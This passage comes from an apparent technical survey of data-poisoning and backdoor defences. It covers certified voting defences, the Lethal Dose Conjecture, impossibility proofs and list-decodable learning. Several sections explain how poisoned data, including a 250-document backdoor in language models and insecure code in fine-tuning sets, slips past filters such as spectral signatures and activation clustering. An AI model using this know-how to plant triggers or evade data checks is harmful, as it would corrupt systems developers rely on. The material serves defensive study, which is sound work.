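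The difference comes from the data. The 1s and 7s form two well-separated groups, so a point that passes the filter can't do much harm. The film review model used counts of 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, and the centres of the two classes were close together. An attacker could combine irrelevant words in many ways and still stay close to the centre.

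The researchers then removed this advantage by having the filter compute the centres from the poisoned data, as a real developer would have to. The digit classifier was still safe with 5% poison or less. With 30%, its error rose to 40%, from about 1% without poison, because the attacker's points had shifted the centres and therefore the filter.

Computing the certificate requires the clean dataset, so a developer who suspects the whole corpus cannot compute it. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it at the design stage to compare defences on data that the developer has good reason to trust.

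### Splitting the data among a thousand models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to certify individual predictions using only the data the developer actually has. With 1,000 models it works like this:

1. Compute a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of 1,000 parts. The assignment depends on nothing but the example itself, so adding an example never moves the others.
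2. Train 1,000 separate models, each on one part.
3. Run a new input through all 1,000 models and take the most common answer.
4. Work out from the vote how many changes to the training data it would take to reverse the result.

Suppose 700 models classify a road sign as "stop" and 300 as "yield". Adding or removing one training example changes one part of the data, and so at most one model's vote. Each switch from "stop" to "yield" narrows the 400-vote lead by two, so 200 switches produce a tie. The certificate is therefore 200 changes if ties go to "stop", and 199 if they go to "yield". Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another. A certificate of 200 therefore covers 200 added examples but only 100 altered ones.

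This calculation is cautious because it treats a model as lost if its part of the training data contains even one bad example, though many models would survive that. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models that never saw poisoned data.

More models allow larger certificates, up to half the number of models, but each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on two standard image collections, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes). The last column gives the number of changes for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

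| Images | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none |

On photographs, the defence could guarantee half of its answers against nine changes to the 50,000 training images, but its accuracy fell to only 70%. With 1,000 models voting, it got more than half of the images wrong even without an attack.

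In principle, the method would stop the gibberish backdoor. If the training text were split into 1,000 parts, 250 poisoned documents could affect at most 250 models, leaving at least 750 clean. But the developer would have to train 1,000 language models, each on a thousandth of the text, and it isn't obvious how to count votes when the answers are paragraphs rather than one of ten labels.

The guarantee disappears once the attacker can reach every part. That takes only 1,000 well-placed examples, or 0.01% of a corpus of ten million, and 1,000 models can certify an answer against at most 500 changes. If the attacker has altered the entire corpus, all 1,000 models have learned from the attacker's data and may well all give the attacker's answer. The formula then gives the maximum certificate of 500. This is still correct, since no dataset within 500 changes of the developer's would give a different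 answer. But the honest dataset is millions of changes away, so a high certificate is not evidence that the data were clean.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, argue that no defence could tolerate much more poison than a vote among models can. Let n be the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to answer a particular question correctly. They conjecture that with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. They assume that the attacker knows what clean data look like and can both add and remove examples.

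For a question that takes 1,000 clean examples to learn, a training set of one million could tolerate on the order of 1,000 poisoned examples, or 0.1%. At that level, a random sample of 1,000 examples will contain one poisoned example on average, so a sample large enough to learn from can't be relied on to be clean. If the million examples are split into 1,000 equal parts and one model is trained on each, every model has just enough data to learn from, and a vote of 700 to 300 would certify the prediction against 200 changes. If the conjecture is true, no other defence can beat this by more than a constant factor, and tolerating more poison requires learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training the models on randomly varied copies of their images. The number of changes they could certify against roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a set of traffic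 signs, at similar accuracy.

"Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning" proves its conjecture only for some simplified problems. In one, the learner already knows which examples belong together and only has to match k groups to k names. That takes about k clean examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the data defeats any defence. In another, the learner has to memorise m unrelated facts, and the tolerable share is about 1/m. The paper also proves the conjecture for classes of data that form round clouds of equal width. It remains unproven for large neural networks.

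The conjecture is consistent with the finding of Souly and colleagues that about 250 documents planted a backdoor in corpora of very different sizes, though the finding isn't evidence for it. The two seem to conflict because the conjecture implies that, if n stays the same, a corpus 20 times as large should tolerate 20 times as much poison. But the conjecture describes the limit of the best possible defence, and Souly and colleagues trained their models in the ordinary way, which can fail far below that limit. A successful defence against 250 documents in a large corpus wouldn't contradict the conjecture either.

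Of the three problems, memorising unrelated facts may be the closest to what happens with rare material in web text. If each of the m facts appears equally often, N/m is the number of copies of each fact, and an attacker needs roughly that many false copies to overturn one. Adding new facts to the corpus, rather than more copies of the old ones, doesn't make any fact harder to overturn. A secret trigger is the extreme case because honest documents never contain it. A very good learner might still infer from the rest of the corpus that a strange string shouldn't change what comes next, but ordinary training evidently doesn't produce that inference when the corpus contains 250 examples where the string does change it.

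An older theorem gives a third rate of growth. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) considers a failure that already has a small chance of happening when the data are clean, such as misclassifying one particular image. It proves that an attacker who sees the whole training set can make that failure nearly certain by replacing about √N of the examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is roughly 1,000 in a million, or 10,000 in a hundred million. This too is compatible with the conjecture, because the theorem applies only if the initial chance of failure isn't too small, and with a good defence that chance can shrink very fast as the data grow. All the replacement examples in this attack have correct labels, which matters for developers who check their data by hand.

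### When the attacker can replace everything

All of these results put some limit on the attacker. Without one, there is a short proof that no learner can be relied on.

Let U and V be two possible worlds, each with its own distribution of honest examples, and choose a question whose correct answer is different in the two. For instance, a certain mushroom is edible in V and poisonous in U. The attacker can replace all N examples and behaves as follows:

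- If U is the real world, the attacker throws away the honest corpus and supplies N examples drawn from V.
- If V is the real world, the attacker does nothing.

In both worlds, the learner receives N examples drawn from V. Let p be the probability that it answers "edible". Since the data have the same distribution, p is the same in both worlds. The learner is right with probability p in V and at most 1 − p in U. These can't both be above one half, so no learner is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss on this question. With K possible worlds and K different answers, the attacker can give the corpus the same distribution in every world, and the best possible guarantee falls to 1/K, the same as guessing without any data.

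The proof holds for any corpus size, computing power or model design, so improving these won't help. It also rules out detection. If a scanner raised an alarm on 95% of the corpora that this attacker supplies in U, it would also raise an alarm on 95% of the honest corpora in V, because the two are indistinguishable.

A theorem by Wang and colleagues shows how much of the corpus the attacker has to change. Let δ be the total variation distance between U and V, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds assign to any one event. It runs from 0 for identical worlds to 1 for worlds with nothing in common. The attacker can make a corpus from U look exactly like one from V by replacing δ · N examples on average, so replacing the whole corpus is necessary only when the worlds have nothing in common. If the two worlds differ only in what people write about one mushroom,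 and 0.001% of documents mention it, replacing 0.001% of the corpus is enough.

The one-half limit is a special case. Readings of 10 and readings of 1,000 have nothing in common, so δ is 1. But an attacker who is active in both worlds can make the two sets of readings identical, with half at 10 and half at 1,000. This takes half as many changes in each world as it would take to match them by corrupting only one.

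Despite the proof, a model trained on a fully exposed corpus may still be useful, because the attacker may have changed very little. The attacker must also be able to write a convincing corpus from another world, which is easy for a small fine-tuning set but not for the whole web.

### What escapes the proof

The proof assumes the attacker can imitate V completely while U is true. A limit on how far each example can move may prevent this. In the thermometer example, a limit of half a degree per reading kept the average within half a degree of the truth, which rules out any world with a very different temperature. Such a limit is enough only if the same answer is right in every world that remains possible, and it is much less clear that this holds for neural networks than for averages.

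The proof also assumes that the learner has only the corpus. Any information the attacker couldn't influence may break the tie, such as a hash from before the intrusion, a reliable range for the answer, or a few examples from a trusted source. Wang and colleagues prove that a developer needs at least 0.9/δ randomly drawn clean examples to tell U from V correctly at least 95% of the time in either world. When the choice is between 10 and 1,000, one trusted reading settles it. For the mushroom, where δ is 0.001%, the developer would need at least 90,000 trusted documents chosen at random, but a single trusted document about that mushroom would be enough.

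## Checking what a poison filter assumes about the data

A developer that suspects poisoning will usually try to filter out the poison. A poison filter scores each training example for how suspicious it is and removes the highest scorers, and the developer trains on the rest. This takes much less compute than training a thousand models on separate parts of the data. But every filter assumes that poison differs from ordinary data in some particular way, and that assumption can fail long before an attacker controls the whole corpus.

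### A trigger can look like any other feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. Their first example uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and kept the labels, which were still correct. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat worked as a backdoor, but an unaltered dataset could plausibly include cats in hats too.

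Training data can contain natural backdoor triggers even when nobody has altered it. For example, ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to another picture can make an ordinary model label it "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that activation clustering, a well-known filter, could not tell sets of images containing such triggers from clean sets.

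The reasoning resembles the earlier impossibility proof. Cats in the photos may be wearing hats because the photographers liked them that way or because an attacker added the hats, and a filter that uses only the files can't distinguish the two cases.

The two examples illustrate the claim but don't prove it. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a formal version, that no detector can work against every backdoor without some information about the adversary, except when the data can take very few values. Detection can still succeed in specific cases, as the paper notes, and it often does. The argument also doesn't apply to a developer with outside evidence, such as the original photographs without the hats. Natural triggers can still do harm, since anyone can exploit the tennis ball whether or not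 somebody planted it.

What follows is that every filter needs an assumption, which a developer can examine. Khaddaj and colleagues found four in existing defences.

### Poisoned examples form a separate group

The most common assumption is that poisoned examples differ from clean ones in the model's internal representation, the lists of numbers that its layers compute from each input. For example, if a model classifies a picture of a plane as a bird only because of one odd pixel, its internal numbers for that picture should differ from those for real birds.

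Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a filter:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and collect the internal numbers for every example with a given label.
2. Find their average, and the direction in which they vary most.
3. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. Remove the highest scorers and retrain. The number to remove is 1.5 times the developer's upper estimate of how many examples are poisoned.

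On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a model misclassify over 90% of pictures with the trigger. The filter often removed every poisoned image, and retraining then brought the misclassification rate to within one percentage point of a clean model's. Tran and colleagues also proved that the filter works if the squared distance between the averages of the clean and poisoned groups is at least 6σ²/ε, a threshold that rises as poison gets rarer. Here ε is the poisoned share, which must be below one half, and σ² is an upper bound on the variance within each group.

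*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a filter that splits the examples in each class into two groups with similar activations in the last hidden layer. It always produces two groups, even when the class is clean, so it needs another rule to decide whether either group is poison. One option is to check how well separated the groups are and, if they are far apart, discard the smaller one. Chen and colleagues state that this requires the adversary to be unable to poison more than half the data.

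Both filters remain standard points of comparison, but their results vary widely by attack. *RPP* (2026) compares many filters on ten attacks. Spectral signatures caught 93.1% of the poison in a classic patch attack and activation clustering caught 97.8%, but against an attack called Narcissus they caught 12.1% and 9.3%. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that an attacker can deliberately blur the separation between poisoned and clean data while the backdoor still works. However, the two filters caught 84% to 92% of the poison in what appear to be the same attacks in the *RPP* comparison, so the results probably depend heavily on the settings.

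The assumption is even weaker when the poison has no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) fine-tuned three models on programming tasks after replacing some of the secure solutions with insecure ones that did the same job, leaving the task descriptions unchanged. Even in its best result, on one of the newer models with 20% of the data poisoned, the spectral signatures method missed three quarters of the poison, and half of the examples it flagged were clean. Activation clustering did only slightly better.

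Improta also tried Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns. It caught 58% of the poison when 5% of the data was poisoned and 62% when 20% was. The rate hardly changed because Semgrep's rules don't depend on the other examples in the corpus. If every example were insecure, it would presumably catch a similar proportion and still miss more than a third.

### When poison becomes the majority

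A filter that compares examples with their neighbours can fail even when poisoned examples make up a low share of the whole dataset. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested an attack that put a small white square on some CIFAR-10 images and labelled them all as one class. Activation clustering caught 91.6% of these images when they made up 1% of the dataset and 96.0% when they made up 5%. At 10% it caught none. The backdoor worked on 97.2% of test images with the square.

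The reason probably lies in the poisoned share of the target class, which is

p / (q + p),

where p is the poisoned share of the whole dataset and q is the share that the class had before the attack. Each CIFAR-10 class starts with 10% of the images. Adding 5% poison makes the target class one third poisoned, and adding 10% makes it half poisoned. To avoid false alarms, Tamang's version of the filter flags a group only if it contains no more than 35% of its class. At 10% poison, the filter flagged nothing among 50,000 images in any of five runs. Tamang did not check whether the two hidden groups really matched the clean and poisoned images. On a set of chest X-rays, 10% poison made up only 28% of the target class, and clustering caught 99.5% of it.

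Spectral signatures failed at the same point. Their AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, was 0.545, where 0.5 is guessing. Even a perfect ordering could reach only about 0.78 here, because Tamang ranked the scores within each class. Tamang does not explain this failure, but the filter's scoring method suggests a reason. Suppose that along the chosen direction every clean example sits at 0 and every poisoned one at 10.

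| Poisoned share of the class | Average | Score of a clean example | Score of a poisoned example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| 50% | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 1 |
| 100% | 10 | none left | 0 |

At 50%, the average is halfway between the groups and the scores are equal. Beyond that, the clean examples look like the outliers, and the filter removes them first. Discarding the smaller group would do the same. A developer with a mostly poisoned class would then be better off without the filter. At 100%, the filter can only rank poisoned examples against each other. (A later section covers tests of such filters on wholly poisoned text.)

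### Coordinated poison among ordinary outliers

Many older filters flag examples that are outliers in the data or that a model fits badly. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters. Two measure an example's distance from the centre of a class, one its distance from its nearest neighbours, one how poorly it fits the main patterns of variation, and one how poorly a trained model fits it.

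These filters defeated all the earlier attacks that the researchers tried, but those attackers had not tried to evade the filters. Koh and colleagues designed attacks that did, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's error from 12% to 29%.

A poisoned example can be far from all the honest data and still have close neighbours if the attacker puts other poisoned examples beside it. Training also tends to fit twenty similar examples better than a single odd one, so none of the twenty looks badly fitted. Filters based on class centres are harder to fool this way, because 3% poison barely moves a centre. For those filters, the researchers searched for the most harmful points that would still pass. Their attacker knew the clean training data, the training method and the test set, which is more than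 most real attackers would know, and the models were simple linear classifiers. Even so, the result shows why a filter's success against an attacker who ignored it is weak evidence that the filter works.

Researchers disagree on whether poison should be hard or easy for a model to learn. In *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) train a model on the suspect data, remove the examples whose labels the model gives a very low probability, and repeat. The method targets mislabelled data meant to make a model worse overall, and they tested it with up to 10% poison. They explain that it works because a large majority of the data is clean, so the model can learn the correct labels.

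*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) starts from the opposite observation, that models learn backdoored examples more easily than clean ones. Its method trains on the examples that the model fits best, which contain a higher share of poison, to concentrate the poison further. The resulting model recognises the backdoor and can pick out the remaining poison. No fixed cutoff separates poisoned examples from clean ones precisely, because the model also fits some clean examples very well. A developer who expects a backdoor would remove the easy examples, while one who expects wrong labels would remove the hard ones. If all the data are poisoned, neither the easy half nor the hard half is cleaner.

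### Triggers of a known form

A second family of defences relies on what the trigger looks like. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that assumes the trigger is a small change to the image. It examines the trained model instead of the data, searching for the smallest change that would make the model assign any image to each class. A class that needs a much smaller change than the others is suspect. The hat violates the assumption that the trigger is small, but it doesn't look out of place.

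Searching for a known form of poison has an advantage when corruption is heavy because it doesn't require most examples to be clean. A search for a particular white square would work just as well if the square were in every image. Neural Cleanse does need some normal classes for comparison, so an attacker who planted triggers for every class might escape it. This kind of method also can't detect poison that creates a general bias without a trigger.

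### Poison that doesn't help with clean data

The third assumption is that training on poisoned pictures, such as those with a planted square and a false label, doesn't make a model better at recognising normal pictures, and that training on normal pictures doesn't help it predict the false labels.

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, sort the data into groups. They train a model on a random sample, keep the examples it fits best, and repeat with a smaller and smaller set until they have a group where a model trained on one part does well on the rest. They set this group aside and repeat the process on the remaining data. Then they train one model on each group and test it on every group. A model votes to keep a group if it gets more than half of the group's examples right, and each vote is weighted by the number of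 examples the model was trained on. A group is kept if it receives more than half of the total possible weighted vote.

Suppose 1,000 examples are split into two clean groups of 350 and 250 and a poisoned group of 400. The models trained on the two clean groups vote for each other's groups, so each clean group gets 600 votes. The poisoned group gets only its own 400, and the filter removes it. With 600 poisoned examples and 400 clean ones, the same procedure would keep the poison and remove everything else. Jin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the attacker controls less than half of the data. Under that assumption, their filter reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 test scenarios.

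Khaddaj and colleagues point out that the assumption can fail when poisoned examples have correct labels. For example, a model can still learn something true from a picture of a cat in a hat if the picture is labeled "cat". In their hardest test of this kind, 10% of the training images carried a trigger and a correct label. A model trained after Jin and colleagues' filtering was 86.0% accurate on normal images but only 71.3% accurate on images with the trigger.

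### Natural features with more support than the attack

The fourth assumption is that the features a model needs appear in more training examples than the attacker can alter. The vote among separately trained models depends on this, although it isn't a filter.

Many useful features are rare, however. Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models need such features to do well on new data, and say this is why the vote can certify against only a few changes without losing much accuracy. As the corrupted share grows, fewer natural features have enough support, and none do when the attacker can alter everything.

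### Treating the trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a fifth assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature when exactly k of its training examples have that feature. "Output" here means how strongly the model favours the example's given label. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such example:

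s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

This assumption is appealing because it follows from the attack's purpose. A model trained on no poison should do badly on the attacker's examples, so g(0) is low. If the backdoor works, g is high when the model is trained on all the poison, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the planted one, and there would be no reason for a filter to single out the planted one.

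In one experiment, researchers put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same label. They then trained 100,000 small models, each on a random half of the dataset, and grouped the models by how many poisoned images were in their half. Models trained on more poisoned images had higher outputs on the poisoned images, while outputs on clean images stayed flat.

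A developer doesn't know which feature to measure, so the detection method considers all of them together. It uses many models trained on random subsets of the data to estimate how much each training example changes the output on every other example. Poisoned examples should strongly reinforce one another, so the method searches for the group whose members affect each other most, relative to how much the rest of the data affects them. An exact search would take far too long, so the method starts from random groups and swaps examples in and out as long as that helps. Examples that appear most often in the final groups get the highest scores.

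They tested this on eight attacks, with between 1.5% and 10% of the data poisoned, and usually removed the top-scoring 10% of examples. After retraining, accuracy on images with the trigger was 83% to 85%, within a percentage point of accuracy on normal images. Accuracy on normal images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Activation clustering barely helped against the four attacks that used false labels. Jin and colleagues' filter did slightly better than the new method on six of the eight attacks, but clearly worse on the other two.

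One of the eight attacks used more poison, with false labels on 5% of the images, so a random half of the dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned ones. That was enough for the backdoor to work fully, and adding more made no difference. The measured strength was therefore close to zero, and the poisoned examples no longer stood out. Training on random 30% subsets instead, with about 750 poisoned images in each, fixed this. With heavier corruption, a developer would need smaller and smaller subsets, until they were too small to train a useful model. If every example contains the trigger, a developer can't use subsets to test what happens without it.

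The method also takes a lot of compute. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each experimental setting, which was possible only because the models and images were small. Training that many large language models would be infeasible.

### Training against poison instead of removing it

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) describes a defense that leaves suspect examples in the training data. It adapts adversarial training, which normally prepares a model for small malicious changes to its inputs. At each step, the developer splits a batch of training images into two parts and slightly alters the images in one part so that training on them would make the model misclassify the images in the other. The developer then trains the model on both parts with the original labels. Repeating this trains the model to resist poison without the developer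 having to identify the bad examples.

One attack altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. It succeeded in 90% of trials against an ordinary model and in none against a model trained this way. The researchers then increased the poison up to 10% of the dataset, which meant altering all 5,000 images in one class. The attack's success rate rose only gradually, and the defence still reduced it at 10%. They argue that filters would fail catastrophically in this situation, where the class has no unaltered examples left for comparison.

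Filters did better when there was less poison and it was easy to spot. In another test, the researchers retrained only a model's last layer on data with 1% poison. Two filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, fully stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, although the researchers had given them the exact number of poisoned examples. Training against poison reduced the attack's success from 100% to 10%, but it also lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 88.6% and took 40 minutes instead of eight.

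This defence's success also depends on the size and kind of change the attacker makes. The developer has to set a perturbation bound in advance, and an attacker who exceeds it may get through. In tests with a small patch as the trigger, training against patches of random noise reduced the attack success rate from 70% to 30% for a noisy checkerboard, but only from 80% to 66% for a Firefox logo. Training against patches cut from other photographs reduced both rates to about 26%.

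### Questions to ask before relying on a filter

- What does the filter compare each example with? If the answer is the rest of the corpus, it needs a clean majority, often within each class or topic as well as overall. A filter with an outside standard, such as Semgrep's rules or a set of trusted examples, may not.
- How many poisoned examples would it leave behind? A filter that catches 90% of 5,000 poisoned images leaves 500. In Tamang's experiments, 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images were enough for a backdoor that worked 91.7% of the time.
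- Who decides how much to remove? *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes this as a challenging question. Removing 10% of a poisoned set of captioned images worked there and did little harm to normal performance, because most of the poison had much higher scores than the clean data. A developer who doesn't know the poisoned share can't count on that.
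- What does it flag when the data are clean? Activation clustering flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images in two of Tamang's five runs, and none in the other three. With one of Improta's code models, a version of it flagged about 61% of a clean dataset.
- Has anyone attacked it with full knowledge of how it works? Tamang's attacks, for example, made no attempt to avoid detection.
- What would failure look like? At 10% poison, Tamang's clustering filter flagged nothing, just as it did in most of the clean runs. One way for a developer to find out what such silence means is to plant harmless triggers of its own in a copy of the data, at several different shares, and see at what point the filter stops finding them.

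## Using a small trusted set when most of the data are bad

When half or more of the data may be bad, no learner can guarantee a single good answer. It may still be able to return a short list that includes one, and a few trusted examples may be enough to pick it out. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) analyzes what these two approaches can achieve.

### A list with one good answer on it

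The learner receives n data points. An unknown subset of αn points is drawn at random from the honest distribution, and the rest can be anything, including points chosen by an adversary who has seen the honest ones. A problem is list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within a stated distance of the truth.

Suppose α is 0.1, so that 100 of a developer's 1,000 readings are honest, and these all lie within half a unit of 10. The attacker writes the other 900 and places them in groups of 100 around 20, 30 and so on up to 100. The data then contain ten groups that look equally believable. A learner can't identify the honest group, but it can list ten answers (10, 20, 30 and so on), one of which is right.

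The attacker could instead put all 900 readings around 50. That would move the median to about 50, but the learner would still list both 10 and 50, even though one group is nine times as large. Scattering the 900 evenly between 0 and 1,000 would achieve even less, because there would be only about one false reading per unit and no false group to report. The attacker could also place the readings very close to the honest ones, but this would move the best answer on the list only slightly. Charikar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to much more complicated data, where bad points either resemble the good ones and do little harm or differ a lot and form separate groups.

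The list grows roughly as 1/α because each answer on it needs enough data points to support it. The correct answer has αn supporting points, so the learner can ignore any candidate with far fewer. If the candidates are far enough apart that no point supports two of them, m candidates need at least m · αn points. There are only n points, so m can't exceed 1/α, which is ten in the example. The paper's theorem allows between 1/α and 2/α answers, and the longer lists give a smaller error. No method can guarantee a much shorter list, since the attacker can always build about 1/α groups of equal size.

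The developer has to choose α in advance. If it assumes 0.1 and the true share is 0.05, the honest group has only 50 readings and the learner may leave it out. If it assumes 0.01 to be safe, the list may contain 100 or more answers.

### Letting trusted examples choose

In semi-verified learning, the learner also receives k verified examples guaranteed to come from the honest distribution. With the ten groups above, one trusted reading of 10.3 is enough to identify the honest group. In general, Charikar and colleagues expect that a number of trusted examples proportional to log m is enough to choose among m answers, so the number needed grows slowly as the honest share falls.

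The untrusted data are still useful because a few trusted examples alone give little information about anything complicated. Suppose each example consists of 10,000 measurements, each with standard deviation σ, and the developer wants to estimate the average of every measurement. A single honest example is typically about 100σ from the true average, counting all the measurements together. The best answer on the list is within about σ√(log(2/α)/α), ignoring a constant factor, however many measurements there are. With α = 0.1, that is about 5.5σ. To get that close using only trusted examples, the developer would need to average more than 300 of them.

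More trusted examples make the choice from the list more reliable, but they don't improve the answers on it. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that the error in this kind of learning typically depends on α and doesn't shrink as the number of clean examples grows.

These results are far from a method for training a language model. The main theorem applies only when the loss is convex, meaning that the error surface is bowl-shaped with no false low points, and the loss of a neural network is not convex. Charikar and colleagues point out that even for a simple linear classifier their bound is essentially uninformative, because a model that gives both classes equal probability would also satisfy it.

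The guarantee is also limited to average error on honest data, so the "good" answer on the list could be a model with a hidden backdoor, which trusted examples without the trigger would not expose.

### When one honest reviewer in a thousand is enough

A learner can tolerate a much smaller honest share if it knows which answers came from the same person. In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) consider a large set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of many products is good. Each reviewer answers r randomly chosen questions, and honest reviewers make no mistakes. The learner can recover nearly all the correct answers if more than 1/2ʳ of the reviewers are honest and it has the true answers to a fixed number of randomly chosen questions. With ten questions per reviewer, the threshold is 1/1,024.

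The reason is easiest to see when each reviewer answers two questions. There are four possible pairs of answers (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no). If more than 25% of reviewers are honest, more than 25% of those who answered a given pair of questions gave the true answers. The four shares must add up to 100%, so at least one false pair has less than 25%, and the learner can rule it out. Doing this for every pair of questions leaves only a few very different sets of answers, and the learner uses the trusted answers to choose between them. If exactly 25% are honest, the dishonest reviewers can give each false pair a 25% share too, so the data look random and contain no information.

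Honest mistakes raise the threshold. If honest reviewers answer ten questions each and get each one wrong 10% of the time, the honest share must be above 1/1.8¹⁰, or about 0.28%. The method also needs on the order of nʳ reviewers, where n is the total number of questions and r is the number each reviewer answers. For 1,000 questions, that means about a million reviewers if each answers two, but 10³⁰ if each answers ten. An attacker who could register unlimited reviewers could also easily push the honest share below any threshold.

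### A longer list for a more accurate answer

Short lists have limited accuracy. For data that follow a bell curve in every direction, the best answer on a list of roughly 1/α is off by something like √log(1/α) standard deviations, and no method can avoid this without a much longer list. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, worked out how much longer. To get within t standard deviations of the true average, the list needs about

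exp(C · log²(1/α) / t²)

answers, where C is a constant. They also proved that no method can do substantially better. The length doesn't depend on the number of measurements per example, which nobody had previously shown to be possible.

If we set C to 1 for illustration, then with α = 0.1 and an error of one standard deviation, the list contains about 200 answers. Halving the error increases that to 1.6 billion. Even a list that long can be usable with some trusted examples, because the number needed to choose from it depends on the logarithm of its length. By the same rough calculation, about 85 trusted examples would be enough to choose from the 1.6 billion answers. With 10,000 measurements per example, reaching the same accuracy from trusted examples alone would take about 40,000 of them.

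The paper's algorithm is impractical because the number of untrusted examples it needs grows exponentially with the length of the list. A list of 200 would require around 10⁸⁷ examples. The result therefore shows what is possible in principle for one well-behaved kind of data, but developers could not run the algorithm on a real corpus.

### When none of the data are honest

As α approaches zero, 1/α grows without limit and the guarantee disappears. If the attacker wrote all 1,000 readings, it could leave the region around 10 empty. A trusted reading of 10.3 would then match nothing on the list, and the developer would at least learn that the corpus was bad. A more careful attacker would put a group of readings at 12, close enough for the trusted reading to select it. Either way, the developer would have been better off ignoring the corpus and using the trusted reading. Charikar and colleagues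 acknowledge that without some assumption about the untrusted data, they can't reduce the amount of trusted data that learning requires.

The difficulty begins well before α reaches zero. At α = 0.001, a corpus of a million examples still contains 1,000 honest ones, but the list may have 1,000 entries or more. The theorem for averages also requires at least as many honest examples as each example has measurements, so 1,000 would be too few for the 10,000 measurements above.

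### How many verified examples defences need

Practical defences use trusted data more directly than this. Most compare suspect images with clean ones, or retrain a suspect model on clean ones. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists how much clean data earlier defences assume. Several need 100 or 1,000 verified clean examples. De-Pois uses 20% of the training data by default, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks towards 0.5%.

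A trusted set's purity can matter more than its size. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of putting a few poisoned examples into the trusted sets of five defences.

| Defence and its purpose | Size of trusted set | Poisoned examples in it | Result with a pure set | Result with the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, finds poisoned images | 100 | 1 | catches 99.95% | catches 3.1% |
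| MNTD, recognises backdoored models | 1,000 | 10 | AUROC 0.999 | AUROC 0.628 |
| I-BAU, removes backdoors | 1,000 | 8 | attack works 12.6% of the time | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse, removes backdoors | 1,000 | 30 | attack works 18.8% of the time | 62.7% |
| MW-Net, trains despite wrong labels | 100 | 20 | accuracy 91.2% | accuracy 81.8% |

Both papers slightly overstate this result when they summarise it as a collapse with less than 1% of the trusted set poisoned, because only the I-BAU test used less than 1%. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse failed at 3%, and MW-Net lost about ten points of accuracy at 20%. Still, a single poisoned image among 100 made the frequency detector far worse than guessing.

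I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both put a reconstructed trigger on some of the trusted images, keep the correct labels, and retrain the model so that it stops responding to the trigger. They are sensitive to poisoned images in the trusted set because those images train the model to respond to it. I-BAU puts the trigger on fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, so Zeng and colleagues think a few poisoned ones can more easily outweigh them.

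### Picking the trusted set from the suspect corpus

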